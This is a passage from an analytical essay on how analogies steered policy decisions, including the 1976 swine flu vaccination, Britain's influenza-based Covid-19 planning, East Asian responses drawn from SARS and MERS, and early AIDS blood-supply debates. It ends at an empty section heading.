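Research on AI metaphors has so far focused more on trust than on regulation. *Metaphors for AI*, Making Science Public's overview of recent work, includes a January 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, who collected over 12,000 metaphors for AI from a nationally representative American sample over 12 months. The warmth and competence implied by people's metaphors predicted whether they trusted and adopted AI, even after controlling for demographics. The overview takes this as evidence that someone could manipulate trust by choosing the right metaphor, but the correlation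 doesn't show that, because people who already trust AI may be more inclined to call it a friend.

Stone (2026) calls strategically chosen metaphors "highly persuasive" in *Narrative Frames*, a classification of metaphors for AI policy debates, and cites the 2013 crime experiments among the evidence. Stone also warns that describing AI development as a race could favour speed over safety. The warning is plausible, but the later crime results suggest that the word "race" alone would change few minds. If the race comparison greatly affects policy, it probably does so through more than wording, such as budgets and plans that assume a rival is about to win.

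### From the laboratory to a ministry

Random assignment lets these experimenters show that a comparison by itself changed what some people recommended, which historians can rarely do. But their participants read one short report, met no rival comparison, answered within minutes and had no stake in the result. A minister hears objections, has colleagues who remember other precedents and must find the money, all of which could weaken the effect. But a minister may also hear the same comparison for months from trusted people, which could strengthen it.

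Even a small effect on individuals can matter when a group votes. Suppose nine committee members decide independently between patrols and education, each with the probabilities from the two-choice experiment. The chance of a majority for patrols is 58% if they all read "virus" and 75% if they all read "beast". The 8-point gap between individuals becomes a 17-point gap between committees. Real members talk before voting, though, and one may propose a rival analogy that undoes the effect. If party loyalty has settled most of the votes in advance, the metaphor will make no difference.

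Treaty negotiations are even less like the laboratory. Delegates follow instructions from their governments, and an earlier treaty may influence them mainly by giving them a text to start from. The crime experiments did not measure that kind of influence.

### Testing a single decision

Historians can start with the order of events to find out whether an analogy steered a particular decision, because an analogy can come early enough to have influenced one decision in a crisis but too late for another. Bush compared Hussein's aggression with the 1930s on 8 August 1990, in the speech that announced the first deployment of American troops to Saudi Arabia. That was five months before the war, but Bush had already ordered the deployment, so the comparison did not clearly come before that decision.

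An analogy used before a decision did not necessarily steer it, because a leader may also use an analogy early for show. Evidence is useful to the extent that it is more likely to exist if the analogy steered the decision than if it did not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a president who goes to war would publicly compare the enemy with Hitler 90% of the time if the analogy had steered the decision and 80% of the time if it had not. A historian who started at even odds would end up only 53% confident that the analogy had steered the decision. Suppose instead that the historian finds a private memo, written before anyone had settled on a policy, that uses the comparison to rule out an option. If such a memo is 50% likely when the analogy steered the decision and 10% likely when it did not, the historian would go from even odds to 83% confidence.

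The next test is whether the analogy predicts the option that leaders chose over its closest alternatives. Almost any argument for toughness predicts some kind of action, so the fact that leaders intervened is weak evidence that the analogy mattered. Khong's study of Vietnam applies this test well. Officials who had Korea in mind had a reason to escalate in Vietnam, but also to do it gradually, because China had entered the Korean War when American troops approached its border. President Johnson did escalate gradually. A general wish to contain communism would explain the escalation, but it would fit a heavier bombing campaign just as well.

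The Hitler analogy explains less about Bush's decisions in the Gulf. It can explain why he would not wait longer for sanctions to work, but not why he stopped once Iraqi forces had left Kuwait, with Hussein still in power. The Allies had fought on in 1945 until Hitler's regime was gone. An aim of freeing Kuwait and protecting Saudi oil, within the limits of what the coalition would support, explains both the war and its early end. The analogy may still have helped to bring about the war, even if it only justified Bush's choice. Spellman and Holyoak write that Bush used it to persuade most of the public, members of Congress and foreign leaders, and without their support the war might have gone differently or not happened.

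Historians also have to check whether cost, capacity or politics would have led to the same choice without any analogy. This is often the hardest part, because officials tend to like precedents that support what they can afford. The problem arises with the American swine flu programme of 1976, early British judgements about mad cow disease and the use of the ozone treaty as a model for climate policy.

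Sometimes it is easier to tell whether an analogy mattered from a minor decision than from the main one. Keeping the Brentwood mail centre open fitted CDC's analogy, but it also spared the Postal Service an expensive closure, so that decision alone cannot show which reason mattered. CDC also advised against testing the building, and cost is a poor explanation for that advice because the Postal Service was willing to arrange the tests.

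## Influenza as the model: swine flu in 1976 and Covid-19 in 2020

In 1976 American officials compared a new strain of influenza with the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. In early 2020 the British government faced a new coronavirus with a plan written for influenza. Officials in South Korea and Taiwan drew instead on two earlier coronaviruses, MERS and SARS. American officials did too much in 1976 and British officials did too little in 2020 because they drew different lessons from influenza.

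### The outbreak at Fort Dix

In January 1976 a respiratory illness spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Most of the sick men had that winter's ordinary strain of influenza. On 4 February a private named David Lewis joined a night march while ill and died. About a week later the CDC found swine influenza virus in samples from him and a few others. Laboratories eventually confirmed 13 cases, and blood tests suggested that the virus had infected about 230 soldiers, though some estimates at the time were as high as 500. The men had not been near pigs, so the virus was passing from person to person.

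In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a study for the US health secretary, the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the public health physician Harvey Fineberg reconstructed what followed. Many people who had lived through the 1918 pandemic had antibodies that reacted with the pig virus, so scientists believed that a close relative of the virus had caused that pandemic. Few people under 50 had them. Many experts also thought that pandemics came about once a decade, as in 1957 and 1968, and that old strains returned once most of the population had no immunity to them. On that theory, a swine strain was nearly due. Neustadt and Fineberg concluded that the specialists had been too confident in theories based on little evidence.

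The 1976 virus resembled the 1918 virus in ways that mattered for immunity, so officials had good reason to expect that most people would have no protection. They had much less reason to expect it to spread as easily or kill as often, and the case for vaccinating the whole country depended on both.

The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 were the obvious rival analogies to 1918. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, gives modern estimates of the share of patients who died in each pandemic: 2.5% to 10% in 1918, at most 0.1% in 1957, and at most 0.2% in 1968. CDC officials took their idea of the possible death toll from 1918. From 1957 and 1968 they took a lesson about timing, because in both years the vaccine had arrived too late to help most people.

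### The decision to vaccinate everyone

David Sencer, the director of the CDC, recommended a national vaccination programme in a memo of 13 March. The memo called a pandemic a strong possibility but gave no odds. Experts later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had privately put the odds at between 2% and 20%. Much of that doubt disappeared as the advice moved up through the government. Within days David Mathews, then health secretary, wrote to the White House budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans in 1976. That figure roughly matched the American death toll of 1918, adjusted for a population that had since doubled.

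President Ford announced the programme on 24 March, after meeting experts who included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the developers of the two main polio vaccines. He asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States". Ford was running for election and had lost a primary the day before the announcement. Refusing would have been risky, because if the pandemic had come, voters would have learned that he had turned down a vaccine, though it would be too simple to say that he acted to win votes.

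In March, Russell Alexander, an epidemiologist on CDC's advisory committee, raised the intermediate option of making and storing the vaccine but injecting people only if the virus spread. Sencer and his colleagues replied that influenza could cross the country faster than health departments could vaccinate people. Sabin supported the programme at first but later favoured stockpiling.

Alexander had also wanted to know what evidence would make the committee change course, but the government never set such a revision trigger. Evidence that might have served as one arrived over the summer. The Southern Hemisphere went through its winter without an outbreak, and British researchers who deliberately infected a few volunteers with the Fort Dix virus saw mostly mild illness. But the 1918 pandemic had begun with a fairly mild wave in spring and become far deadlier in autumn, so an official who believed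 in the analogy could read the lack of cases as what one would expect before a disaster.

### An epidemic that did not come

Vaccination began on 1 October. By then insurers had refused to cover the manufacturers, and Congress had made the federal government liable for claims instead. In November doctors began to report that some recently vaccinated people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. When the government suspended the programme on 16 December, the only outbreak of the virus had been the one at Fort Dix.

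*Guillain-Barré syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (Schonberger et al., 1979) put the excess risk of the syndrome at just under one case for every 100,000 adults vaccinated, or roughly 400 extra cases among more than 40 million people. In a pandemic, few would have thought such a small risk a reason to stop vaccinating, but no pandemic came, so the vaccine had no benefit to offset the risk.

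The critical difference may have been how weakly the virus spread. *Transmissibility of swine flu at Fort Dix, 1976* (Lessler et al., 2007) estimated that each infected soldier infected only about 1.2 others, even in crowded barracks. A virus that spreads so weakly among recruits who sleep in the same room may well die out among civilians. Officials had no such estimate in March 1976, but they could see that weeks had passed since the first cases without any sign of the virus outside the base.

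Sencer and Donald Millar, who had run the programme at CDC, defended the decision thirty years later in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). They argued that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact, and that officials who deal with influenza have to take risks on the public's behalf. Their argument holds up to a point. If a repeat of 1918 would have killed a million Americans, even a 2% chance of that meant an expected loss of 20,000 lives, and the $135 million comes to less than $7,000 for each of them. Nobody knew about the Guillain-Barré risk in advance.

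This is a convincing argument for making the vaccine, but a weaker one for promising in March to inject everyone in October. The right comparison is between vaccinating at once and vaccinating at the first sign of spread, and a stockpile would also have provided most of the benefit. The argument also relies on a death toll like that of 1918. With a toll like that of 1957 or 1968, the expected loss would have been far smaller. Neustadt and Fineberg's criticism, that the government decided more than it had to and made no arrangement to reconsider, holds even if one accepts Sencer's view of the danger.

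### Britain's two scenarios

Britain entered 2020 with a single pandemic strategy, which the Department of Health had published in 2011 and never updated. Officials had written it for influenza. The phrase in Whitehall was "ready for flu, ready for anything", and officials believed they could adapt the strategy to other respiratory diseases.

In one sense Britain had planned for a coronavirus as well. The national risk assessments contained two scenarios for infectious disease. According to Hallett, the influenza scenario in the 2019 edition had 820,000 deaths and 32.8 million people ill, while the scenario for any other new infection had 200 deaths and 2,000 people ill. The second scenario was based on SARS, a coronavirus that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. Planners therefore had no scenario for a pandemic of a new disease other than influenza.

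An expert committee advising the department on new infections had warned of this in 2013, saying that an outbreak was likely but that nobody could yet estimate its probability or impact more precisely. The department still used the SARS figures. From then on, the assumed size of an outbreak depended on the kind of virus that caused it, which is close to judging by surface similarity. SARS stayed small because of when its patients became infectious, and another coronavirus need not share that property.

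The separation affected what Britain built. A programme for dangerous imported infections included contact tracing, isolation facilities and specialist centres, but only for small numbers of cases. It set up four treatment centres for airborne diseases, with two beds each. The pandemic strategy covered the whole population but included none of these measures at scale. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the risk assessments, told the Inquiry that her staff lacked the capacity to plan for many pandemic scenarios.

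### What the influenza strategy carried into 2020

The most important belief officials took from influenza was that they could not stop the virus. According to the strategy, efforts to contain a new virus would almost certainly fail, both in the country where it emerged and once it reached Britain. Local measures might disrupt its spread a little, but planners were not to count on them to gain time.

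The aim therefore became to cope with a pandemic. The strategy assumed that half the population would fall ill and that up to 2.5% of those people would die. Hallett calculates that this would have meant up to 837,500 deaths among the 67 million people living in Britain in 2020. Local services were to prepare for between 210,000 and 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks, perhaps half of them in three weeks. Ministers heard that the country was well prepared, which meant that it was prepared to manage deaths on this scale.

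Epidemiologists distinguish between mitigation and suppression. A government that chooses mitigation slows the epidemic and lowers its peak so that hospitals can cope, but accepts that about as many people will eventually catch the disease as would have otherwise. Suppression means cutting contact between people so sharply that cases fall. The 2011 strategy described the effect of mitigation as uncertain and did not mention suppression. It advised people to practise good hygiene and to stay at home when ill. Healthy people were to carry on with normal life as far as they could, and the government would rely on them to follow advice voluntarily.

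Influenza planning also assumed that medicines would be available early. Britain held a stockpile of influenza antivirals, and the strategy allowed for a vaccine within about four to six months, since manufacturers make a new influenza vaccine every year. A plan to cope makes more sense if it only has to last a few months. In 2020 no antiviral was known to work against the new virus, and Britain began vaccinating in December, nearly a year after scientists identified the virus.

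Testing had only a small role in the plan. If a virus is going to infect half the population regardless, a health service needs little more than enough tests to follow the epidemic. Duncan Selbie, who ran Public Health England (PHE), told the Inquiry that PHE had never planned to do mass testing or mass contact tracing. For a dangerous new infection, PHE used "large scale" to mean a few hundred cases. Government modellers had discussed the limits of laboratory capacity in January 2017, but Selbie said that nobody took steps to expand it before the pandemic.

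### The first weeks of Covid-19

When the virus arrived, the government first tried to slow its spread, much as the influenza strategy would have recommended. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, ministers had few tests and poor surveillance, so they did not realise how far the virus had already spread. By 13 March it was clear that the true number of cases was several times higher than they had thought, and that slowing the spread would not be enough to protect hospitals. The government advised people to avoid social contact on 16 March and ordered a lockdown on 23 March.

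In November 2025, Hallett's *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* called the response "too little, too late" and February 2020 "a lost month". The scientific advisers knew by then that the virus had spread beyond China and was causing far more serious illness there than the official figures showed. The report cites modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July, or 48% of those in the first wave. Hallett also thinks that if the advice of 16 March had come sooner, a lockdown might have been shorter or conceivably unnecessary.

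The 23,000 is an estimate of the toll of a week's delay. It doesn't measure the effect of the influenza analogy, which was at most one of several causes of that delay.

### Whether influenza was really the problem

The Inquiry's best-known finding is that the UK "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Thomas House, a University of Manchester mathematician who works on epidemics, has objected that "we prepared for flu not Covid" explains little. Much of the Inquiry's own evidence supports him.

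Britain was not ready for influenza either. In October 2016 more than 950 officials took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation set in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic. The exercise report concluded that the country's plans and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". If an influenza pandemic as severe as planners assumed had arrived in 2020, it would have killed more people than Covid-19 did in its first wave, and the same shortages of staff, beds and social care would have made it worse.

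The comparison with influenza also did not force anyone to accept mass illness, since a government can close schools and tell people to stay at home during an influenza pandemic. In February 2017, a committee chaired by the prime minister, Theresa May, discussed Cygnus and agreed to look at whether people outside essential services should stay at home, and at more radical ways to control transmission. Officials then drew up a work plan that left both out. The board in charge of the plan did not meet for a year from November 2018. Staff shortages probably explain some of this, since Hammond had warned in 2017 that the Department of Health was not committing enough people to the work.

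Matt Hancock, the health secretary in 2020, told the Inquiry that planning to cope with a disaster instead of preventing one was a significantly bigger error than planning for influenza. He had reason to prefer this explanation, because it put much of the blame on a doctrine he had inherited. He had also been in charge of the strategy for 18 months before the pandemic without changing it. But he may be right that the two errors were distinct.

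Politics and administration explain much of the delay in February and March. Graham Medley, an epidemiologist who advised the government, said it was clear as early as February that the health service would be overwhelmed, according to BBC News' *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told*. By then ministers had evidence about Covid-19 itself to rely on and did not need an analogy. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) attributes the failure to see the danger partly to misleading assurances from the health department.

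House's objection is weaker for testing and contact tracing. The argument that a virus cannot be contained is specific to influenza, which passes from person to person within a few days and often before anyone feels ill, so tracers usually arrive too late. Tracers had somewhat longer with Covid-19, but Britain lacked the laboratories and staff to use the time. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the Inquiry that assuming a response designed for influenza would suit another respiratory virus "did not work out well in practice".

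So the analogy probably affected Britain's response more through what the country had failed to build by January 2020 than through what ministers thought in March. The government dropped the strategy almost as soon as it faced the virus, which also fits this explanation, but it could not create a national testing system in a week. The lack of tests then kept ministers from seeing the epidemic, which contributed to the delay.

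### SARS and MERS as the alternative

SARS and MERS were a readily available alternative to influenza as a model for Covid-19, which is also caused by a coronavirus. Scientists first identified MERS in Saudi Arabia in 2012. In 2015 a traveller brought it home to South Korea, where it spread through hospitals. The authorities quarantined about 17,000 people and stopped it. Afterwards the country added isolation rooms and set up a network of public and private laboratories that could quickly expand testing. It detected its first Covid-19 cases in January 2020 and promptly began to find and isolate people who might be infectious. Taiwan, which had suffered badly from SARS, expanded testing just as fast, quarantined people who had been exposed and restricted international travel early.

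According to Hallett, one of the most striking differences from Britain was that officials in East Asia believed they could halt a virus with the right infrastructure. David Heymann, an epidemiologist who gave expert evidence to the Inquiry, called their methods "good basic epidemiology and outbreak control".

Comparing Covid-19 with SARS or MERS led people to overestimate how deadly it would be. SARS killed 9.6% of known patients and MERS about a third, while Covid-19 killed roughly 1% of the people it infected. But they erred towards caution, and the policy that followed from the comparison would have been much the same with the right figure.

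The analogy explains only part of what South Korea and Taiwan achieved. Taiwan is an island and South Korea has no open land border, so both could enforce border controls more easily. Their officials had also lived through the earlier outbreaks, which led their governments to spend money on laboratories and hospital rooms. Britain had only one confirmed case of SARS, and a British official who made the same comparison in January 2020 would still have lacked the laboratories.

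Britain did know how coronavirus outbreaks could be controlled, though. In 2003 Philip Mortimer, a former head of virology at the Public Health Laboratory Service, wrote that the country needed more local laboratory capacity, contact tracers and isolation beds, and should not assume that it could control another outbreak of SARS. In 2005 the Health Protection Agency reported that contact tracing, quarantine and voluntary isolation at home had controlled SARS elsewhere without a vaccine, a treatment or a rapid test. In 2016 an exercise called Alice simulated 50 cases of MERS with 650 contacts. Its participants discussed South Korea's MERS outbreak at length and asked for a briefing paper on it and a plan to increase testing. The health department never produced the paper and did not assign the exercise's 12 actions to anyone.

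### Why spread before symptoms matters

SARS and influenza differ most in whether people spread them before they feel ill. Transmission is presymptomatic if the person who infects others develops symptoms later, and asymptomatic if that person never does. In both cases, health officials who look for sick people will miss the source.

How much this matters depends on two numbers. R₀ is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune, and θ (theta) is the share of those infections that happen while that person has no symptoms. If officials isolate every patient perfectly as soon as symptoms appear, each case still infects R₀ × θ people on average. The outbreak shrinks only if this product is less than 1, so θ must be less than 1/R₀.

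Suppose, for illustration, that R₀ is 2.5 and officials isolate every patient as soon as symptoms appear. If 10% of transmission comes from people without symptoms, each case still infects 0.25 others, and the outbreak soon ends. *Temporal dynamics in viral shedding and transmissibility of COVID-19* (He et al., 2020) estimated that 44% of Covid-19 transmission took place before symptoms. With that figure, each case infects 1.1 others, so the epidemic keeps growing despite isolation.

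Quarantining contacts can bring the average number of people each case infects below one, because it also isolates people who are infected but still feel well. If tracers reach half of them before they infect anyone, the average falls from 1.1 to 0.55. Reaching contacts in time is much harder with influenza, because less time passes between one case and the next.

| | Pandemic influenza | SARS | Covid-19 |
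|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | From about 0.01% of cases (2009) to as many as 10% (1918) | 9.6% of cases | About 0.7% to 1.2% of infections |
| Widespread infection without symptoms | Yes | No | Yes |
| Spread before symptoms | Yes | Little or none | Yes |
| British planners' view of containment before 2020 | Almost certainly impossible | Basic contact tracing would be enough | No scenario at this scale |

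SARS was therefore the better guide to which controls could work, but influenza was the better guide to who could pass on the virus. According to evidence given to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), the SARS epidemic ended because people were most infectious while they had symptoms, so isolating them broke the chain of transmission. Anyone who assumed the same of Covid-19 would look only for people with symptoms and place no restrictions on anyone else.

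### How SARS misled

British officials made this inference in writing. On 28 January 2020, Public Health England prepared a short paper, *Are asymptomatic people with 2019nCoV infectious?*, for SAGE, the group of scientists that advises the government in emergencies. The paper began with what researchers knew about SARS, in which patients carried little virus at first. Tests of the nose and throat found it in only 32% of patients about three days into the illness and in 68% by day 14, and the amount in the airways peaked around day 10.

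There were no such measurements for the new virus, so PHE relied on its similarities to the earlier one. The two viruses were genetically related. Both appeared to enter human cells through the same receptor, a protein called ACE2, and the illnesses seemed to follow a similar course. PHE therefore made the "reasonable assumption" that patients would again shed most virus late in the illness and carry less of it early on.

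The analogy was careful, and its key likeness was plausibly causal, since the receptor helps determine which tissues a virus infects. But it was wrong about when the virus spreads. The paper itself noted that influenza and rhinovirus, a cause of the common cold, can spread before symptoms, so it contained an alternative comparison. PHE instead chose the most closely related virus as its model.

The paper also listed three early signs that people might spread the virus without symptoms. A ten-year-old boy in China had tested positive without feeling ill. A Chinese doctor had described a traveller who seemed to have infected colleagues at a conference before having any symptoms. A woman linked to Germany's first case had probably caught the virus from her parents while they still felt well. None of this was conclusive, since the boy had not been shown to infect anyone and the conference story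 came from the news media. PHE reasonably concluded that the data were "not adequate to provide evidence for major asymptomatic/subclinical transmission" and asked for more detailed information. The Irish Times' *How the world missed the silent spread of the coronavirus* also mentions a few reports from China at the time that suggested spread without symptoms.

The problem was what officials assumed in the meantime. Hancock told the Inquiry that spread without symptoms should have been the "baseline assumption" from the start, according to The Independent. He said PHE had been "adamant" that people without symptoms could not pass on the virus, and that Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, had told him scientists thought it unlikely. If that is accurate, PHE's advice to Hancock was firmer than its own paper. Whitty did tell a meeting on 27 January that he could not guarantee that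 people without symptoms were not infectious.

The assumption affected policy. In early February, the guidance was to quarantine travellers from China only if they had symptoms. The Independent's *Coronavirus* quotes a critic who wrote to Health Protection Scotland at the time to say that this was not enough.

Direct measurements later undercut the comparison with SARS. A review in evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) describes an outbreak in an American care home, where laboratories tested ten people who had not yet developed symptoms. The test copies the virus's genetic material in repeated cycles until there is enough to detect, so a low cycle count means a lot of virus. The ten had counts between 15 and 38, compared with 18 to 30 for people already ill. The review notes that nobody yet knew how much virus people without symptoms released into the air. Even so, the results differed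 from SARS, in which there is little virus to find early on.

Comparing Covid-19 to SARS could mislead officials about symptoms but still give them a useful policy model, because contacts are quarantined whether or not they feel ill. Countries that had quarantined exposed people during SARS or MERS and did so again in 2020 were partly protected against any mistakes about the biology. Participants in Exercise Alice had asked for a plan comparing quarantine with voluntary self-isolation, including for contacts without symptoms, but the health department had not completed it when Covid-19 arrived.

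## Judging an unknown infection by a known one: AIDS and BSE

Scientists took almost three years from the first reported cases of AIDS to identify the virus that caused it. They were still arguing about what kind of agent caused bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease) when the British government had to decide whether beef was safe. Officials therefore judged both diseases by older ones. American epidemiologists compared AIDS with hepatitis B and were right about how AIDS spread, but they could not get blood banks to act fully on the comparison. British officials compared BSE with scrapie, a disease of sheep, and kept relying on that comparison after the evidence pointed against it.

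### What four groups of patients had in common

In June 1981 the CDC reported a rare pneumonia in five gay men in Los Angeles. A month later it reported Kaposi's sarcoma, a rare cancer, in gay men in New York and California. Both illnesses usually appear in people whose immune systems are failing. According to the Institute of Medicine's *HIV And The Blood Supply* (1995), many scientists first looked for the cause in the way gay men lived. Some suspected that having many sexual partners caused the disease, while others suspected "poppers", the amyl nitrite that some men inhaled during sex, or an immune reaction to sperm. For a while people called the disease "gay-related immunodeficiency".

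These guesses were reasonable when nearly all the known patients were gay men, but they became much less plausible in 1982. Early that year a doctor telephoned Bruce Evatt to report that a patient with haemophilia had died of this pneumonia. Evatt ran the CDC division that handled requests for pentamidine, the drug used to treat it. People with haemophilia lack a protein that makes blood clot, and many injected a concentrate of it made from the pooled plasma of thousands of donors. The doctor thought the concentrate had been contaminated with the microbe that causes the pneumonia. Evatt (2006), in *The tragic history of AIDS in the hemophilia population, 1982–1984*, recalls doubting this, because manufacturing would have removed that microbe. It did not remove hepatitis viruses, which infected almost everyone who used the concentrates.

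At about the same time, CDC heard of similar immune failure in Haitian immigrants and in people who injected drugs. Evatt compared the possible causes with the four groups, on a slide from 1982 that looked roughly like this:

| Group | Antibodies to sperm | Amyl nitrite | Signs of past hepatitis B infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay men | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People who injected drugs | No | No | Yes |
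| Haitian immigrants | No | No | Yes |
| People with haemophilia | No | No | Yes |

Hepatitis B spreads through sex and blood, so the argument was that another infection that spread in the same ways would reach the same people. Nobody was proposing that hepatitis B itself caused AIDS. The analogy was useful because the rival explanations failed in three of the four groups. But it was still an inference from a pattern, and several specialists argued that people with haemophilia might have weak immune systems because they had injected so much foreign protein.

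CDC was the only American source of pentamidine, so its records of requests for the drug could show whether the first case was isolated. They contained no earlier request for a patient with haemophilia, but one came from Denver in June 1982 and another from Ohio in July. On 16 July CDC published the three cases and suggested that blood products might be carrying the cause.

### What hepatitis B predicted about blood

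If AIDS spread like hepatitis B, it should also appear in people who had received ordinary transfusions, in the female partners of infected men and in the babies of infected mothers. Some donors would pass it on while feeling well, as healthy carriers of hepatitis B do.

Evidence for each of these arrived within six months. In December 1982 CDC reported on a San Francisco infant who had developed AIDS after transfusions from 19 donors, one of whom later turned out to have the disease. A week later it described four more infants with what looked like AIDS. None was known to have had a transfusion, but their mothers included Haitian immigrants and women who injected drugs. In January 1983 CDC reported immune failure in two women whose partners had AIDS.

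Hospitals could use the comparison with hepatitis B before anyone knew what caused AIDS. CDC's *Current Trends Acquired Immune Deficiency Syndrome (AIDS)* (1982), published that November, advised staff to treat AIDS patients as they would hepatitis B patients. Staff should wear gloves when handling blood, avoid bending or resheathing needles, and clean up spills with bleach. CDC thought spread through the air or casual contact was unlikely, and said AIDS patients should not donate blood.

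The comparison also explained why people with haemophilia were especially at risk. Suppose one donor in 10,000 carries the infection. A patient who receives a single unit of blood has a 0.01% chance of exposure. A batch of concentrate from 5,000 donors has a 39% chance of containing blood from at least one carrier, and a batch from 20,000 donors has an 86% chance. Many patients used several batches a year.

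Hepatitis B was a worse guide to timing and infectiousness. It usually causes symptoms within months, if it causes any, while HIV typically takes years. CDC data in January 1983 put the delay at 4 to 17 months. HIV is also harder to catch from a needle. CDC's 1985 *Recommendations for Preventing Transmission of Infection with Human T-Lymphotropic Virus Type III* (an early name for HIV) puts the risk from an accidental needlestick at 6% to 30% for hepatitis B and less than 1% for HIV. CDC called hepatitis B a "worst case" model for hospitals, since precautions that stopped it should also stop HIV. The error about infectiousness was therefore harmless, unlike the error about timing.

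### The January 1983 meeting

CDC first asked blood banks, manufacturers and patient groups to consider excluding high-risk donors in July 1982. They agreed on the name AIDS and on further study, but not on excluding these donors. CDC tried again on 4 January 1983, at a public meeting in Atlanta with more than 200 people.

The two main proposals from CDC scientists were that blood banks should ask male donors whether they had ever had sex with a man, and should test all donated blood for an antibody to the core of the hepatitis B virus. Blood banks already tested for hepatitis B, but that test detected current infection. The core antibody remains after people recover, so testing for it could identify many donors who had been exposed to infections that spread the way hepatitis B does. According to the official summary of the meeting, reprinted by the Institute of Medicine, 90% of the AIDS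 patients in CDC's files had the antibody, compared with about 5% of volunteer donors.

The proposed test thus applied the analogy directly. It was what blood specialists call a surrogate test, which detects something associated with a disease when nobody can detect the disease itself.

Participants agreed that excluding high-risk donors was desirable, but could not agree on how to do it. Donald Francis, a CDC virologist, tried to get them to name a deadline, or a number of transfusion cases at which the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) advisers would agree to act. That would have worked much like a revision trigger, but the participants did not adopt one. Evatt remembers hearing calls to "show us the agent" and to satisfy Koch's postulates, the traditional standard for proving that a microbe causes a disease. The standard requires researchers to isolate the microbe and reproduce the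 disease with it, which nobody could do for AIDS in 1983.

Nine days later the three main blood banking organisations issued a joint statement. They recommended asking donors about night sweats, fevers, weight loss and contact with AIDS patients, but called questions about sexual preference "inappropriate" and advised against routine laboratory screening. Questions about symptoms could identify donors who were already ill, but the comparison with hepatitis implied that many infectious donors would feel well. The first federal advice on donors, CDC's *Current Trends Prevention of Acquired Immune Deficiency Syndrome (AIDS)* of March 1983, made this point. It asked members of high-risk groups not to give blood, but did not tell blood banks to question donors about sex or to use the core antibody test.

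### Why blood banks resisted

The blood banks had serious arguments. By January, CDC knew of eight haemophilia cases and one convincing transfusion case, in a country where doctors gave about 10 million transfusions a year. Many transfused patients had cancer or other illnesses that could weaken immunity. Gay men were frequent donors in some cities, and asking them publicly about their sex lives might have led to false answers as well as shortages. Gay organisations feared that a ban would add to the stigma. People with haemophilia also had reason to doubt the warning, because the concentrates had helped raise their life expectancy from about 40 in 1960 to 60 in 1980.

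Some blood banks withheld part of the missing proof. Evatt writes that they refused to give CDC the names of donors whose blood had gone to patients who later developed AIDS. Without those names, CDC could not link donors to recipients. Evatt was a leading participant in the dispute and is not a neutral source, but the Institute of Medicine's independent account agrees with his on most of the main events.

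A comparison with swine flu also worked against CDC. In 1976 it had urged the country to vaccinate against swine flu, and the epidemic had not come. The Institute of Medicine concluded that officials used the episode as a model of what happens when the government acts rashly, and that it had damaged CDC's standing with other agencies. An internal Red Cross memo said that CDC "increasingly needs a major epidemic to justify its existence". But the warnings about swine flu and AIDS relied on different evidence. The swine flu virus had not spread beyond one army base in 1976, while by January 1983 doctors had reported more than 700 cases of AIDS, and the number was growing fast.

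Blood banks also underestimated the risk of AIDS from transfusion. In June 1983 their organisations put it at about one case per million patients transfused. They were in effect comparing the number of people already ill with the number of transfusions. That works for an infection that causes illness quickly, but otherwise it leaves out many people who are infected and not yet ill. Suppose the number of people newly infected by transfusion doubles every year. If symptoms take one year to appear, the number of people who fall ill this year is half the number newly infected. If symptoms take five years, it is one thirty-second. Most of the officials involved assumed a delay of about a year, and three years at most, because they were thinking of more familiar viruses.

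Still, some opponents of the proposals did not reject the comparison with hepatitis B. Joseph Bove chaired both the FDA's advisory committee on blood and the blood banks' own committee on infections. In December 1982 he said publicly that the evidence did not justify restricting donations from gay men. In a report to blood bank colleagues on 24 January, he wrote that he had "little doubt" more transfusion cases would surface and that "the most we can do in this situation is buy time". He also worried that courts might read new precautions as an admission that blood could spread AIDS. Bove seems to have accepted much of CDC's prediction but disagreed about how much proof was needed before acting.

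### Would the proposals have worked?

CDC never published the data behind its figure of 90%, and other researchers thought the core antibody test would catch only 25% to 40% of donors with AIDS. But most of them had measured the antibody in entire high-risk groups, which included many people without HIV. In 1985 CDC published a study of donors whose blood had been linked to AIDS in a recipient, and 62% of those donors had the antibody.

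As a rough calculation, if 10 of every 100,000 donations carry HIV, a test that detects 62% of infected donors would catch about six. If 5% of all donors have the antibody, blood banks would discard about 5,000 donations, or some 800 for each infected one removed. At $3 a test, the testing alone would cost about $50,000 for each infected donation caught. Each of those donations might otherwise have gone to as many as three patients. The loss of blood was a real objection. In San Francisco, where infection was much more common, the same test would have looked far better, so a regional policy might have avoided much of the argument.

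Some organisations acted without waiting for agreement. On 17 December 1982 Alpha Therapeutic, which made clotting concentrate, told its suppliers to reject donors who had been to Haiti, had injected drugs or were men who had had sex with men. Its competitors soon began screening too. In July 1983 Stanford University's blood bank began using a different surrogate test, which looked for an abnormal balance of immune cells. Over two years it screened 33,831 donations and discarded 586. Later tests found HIV in about 11 of the discarded donations, which could have infected perhaps 33 people.

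The committee concluded that requiring both the question and the core antibody test would have been reasonable in January 1983. It found that blood banks and the government had instead repeatedly settled for "the least aggressive option that was justifiable". This wording implies that their choices were also justifiable on the evidence of the time.

### What the delay cost

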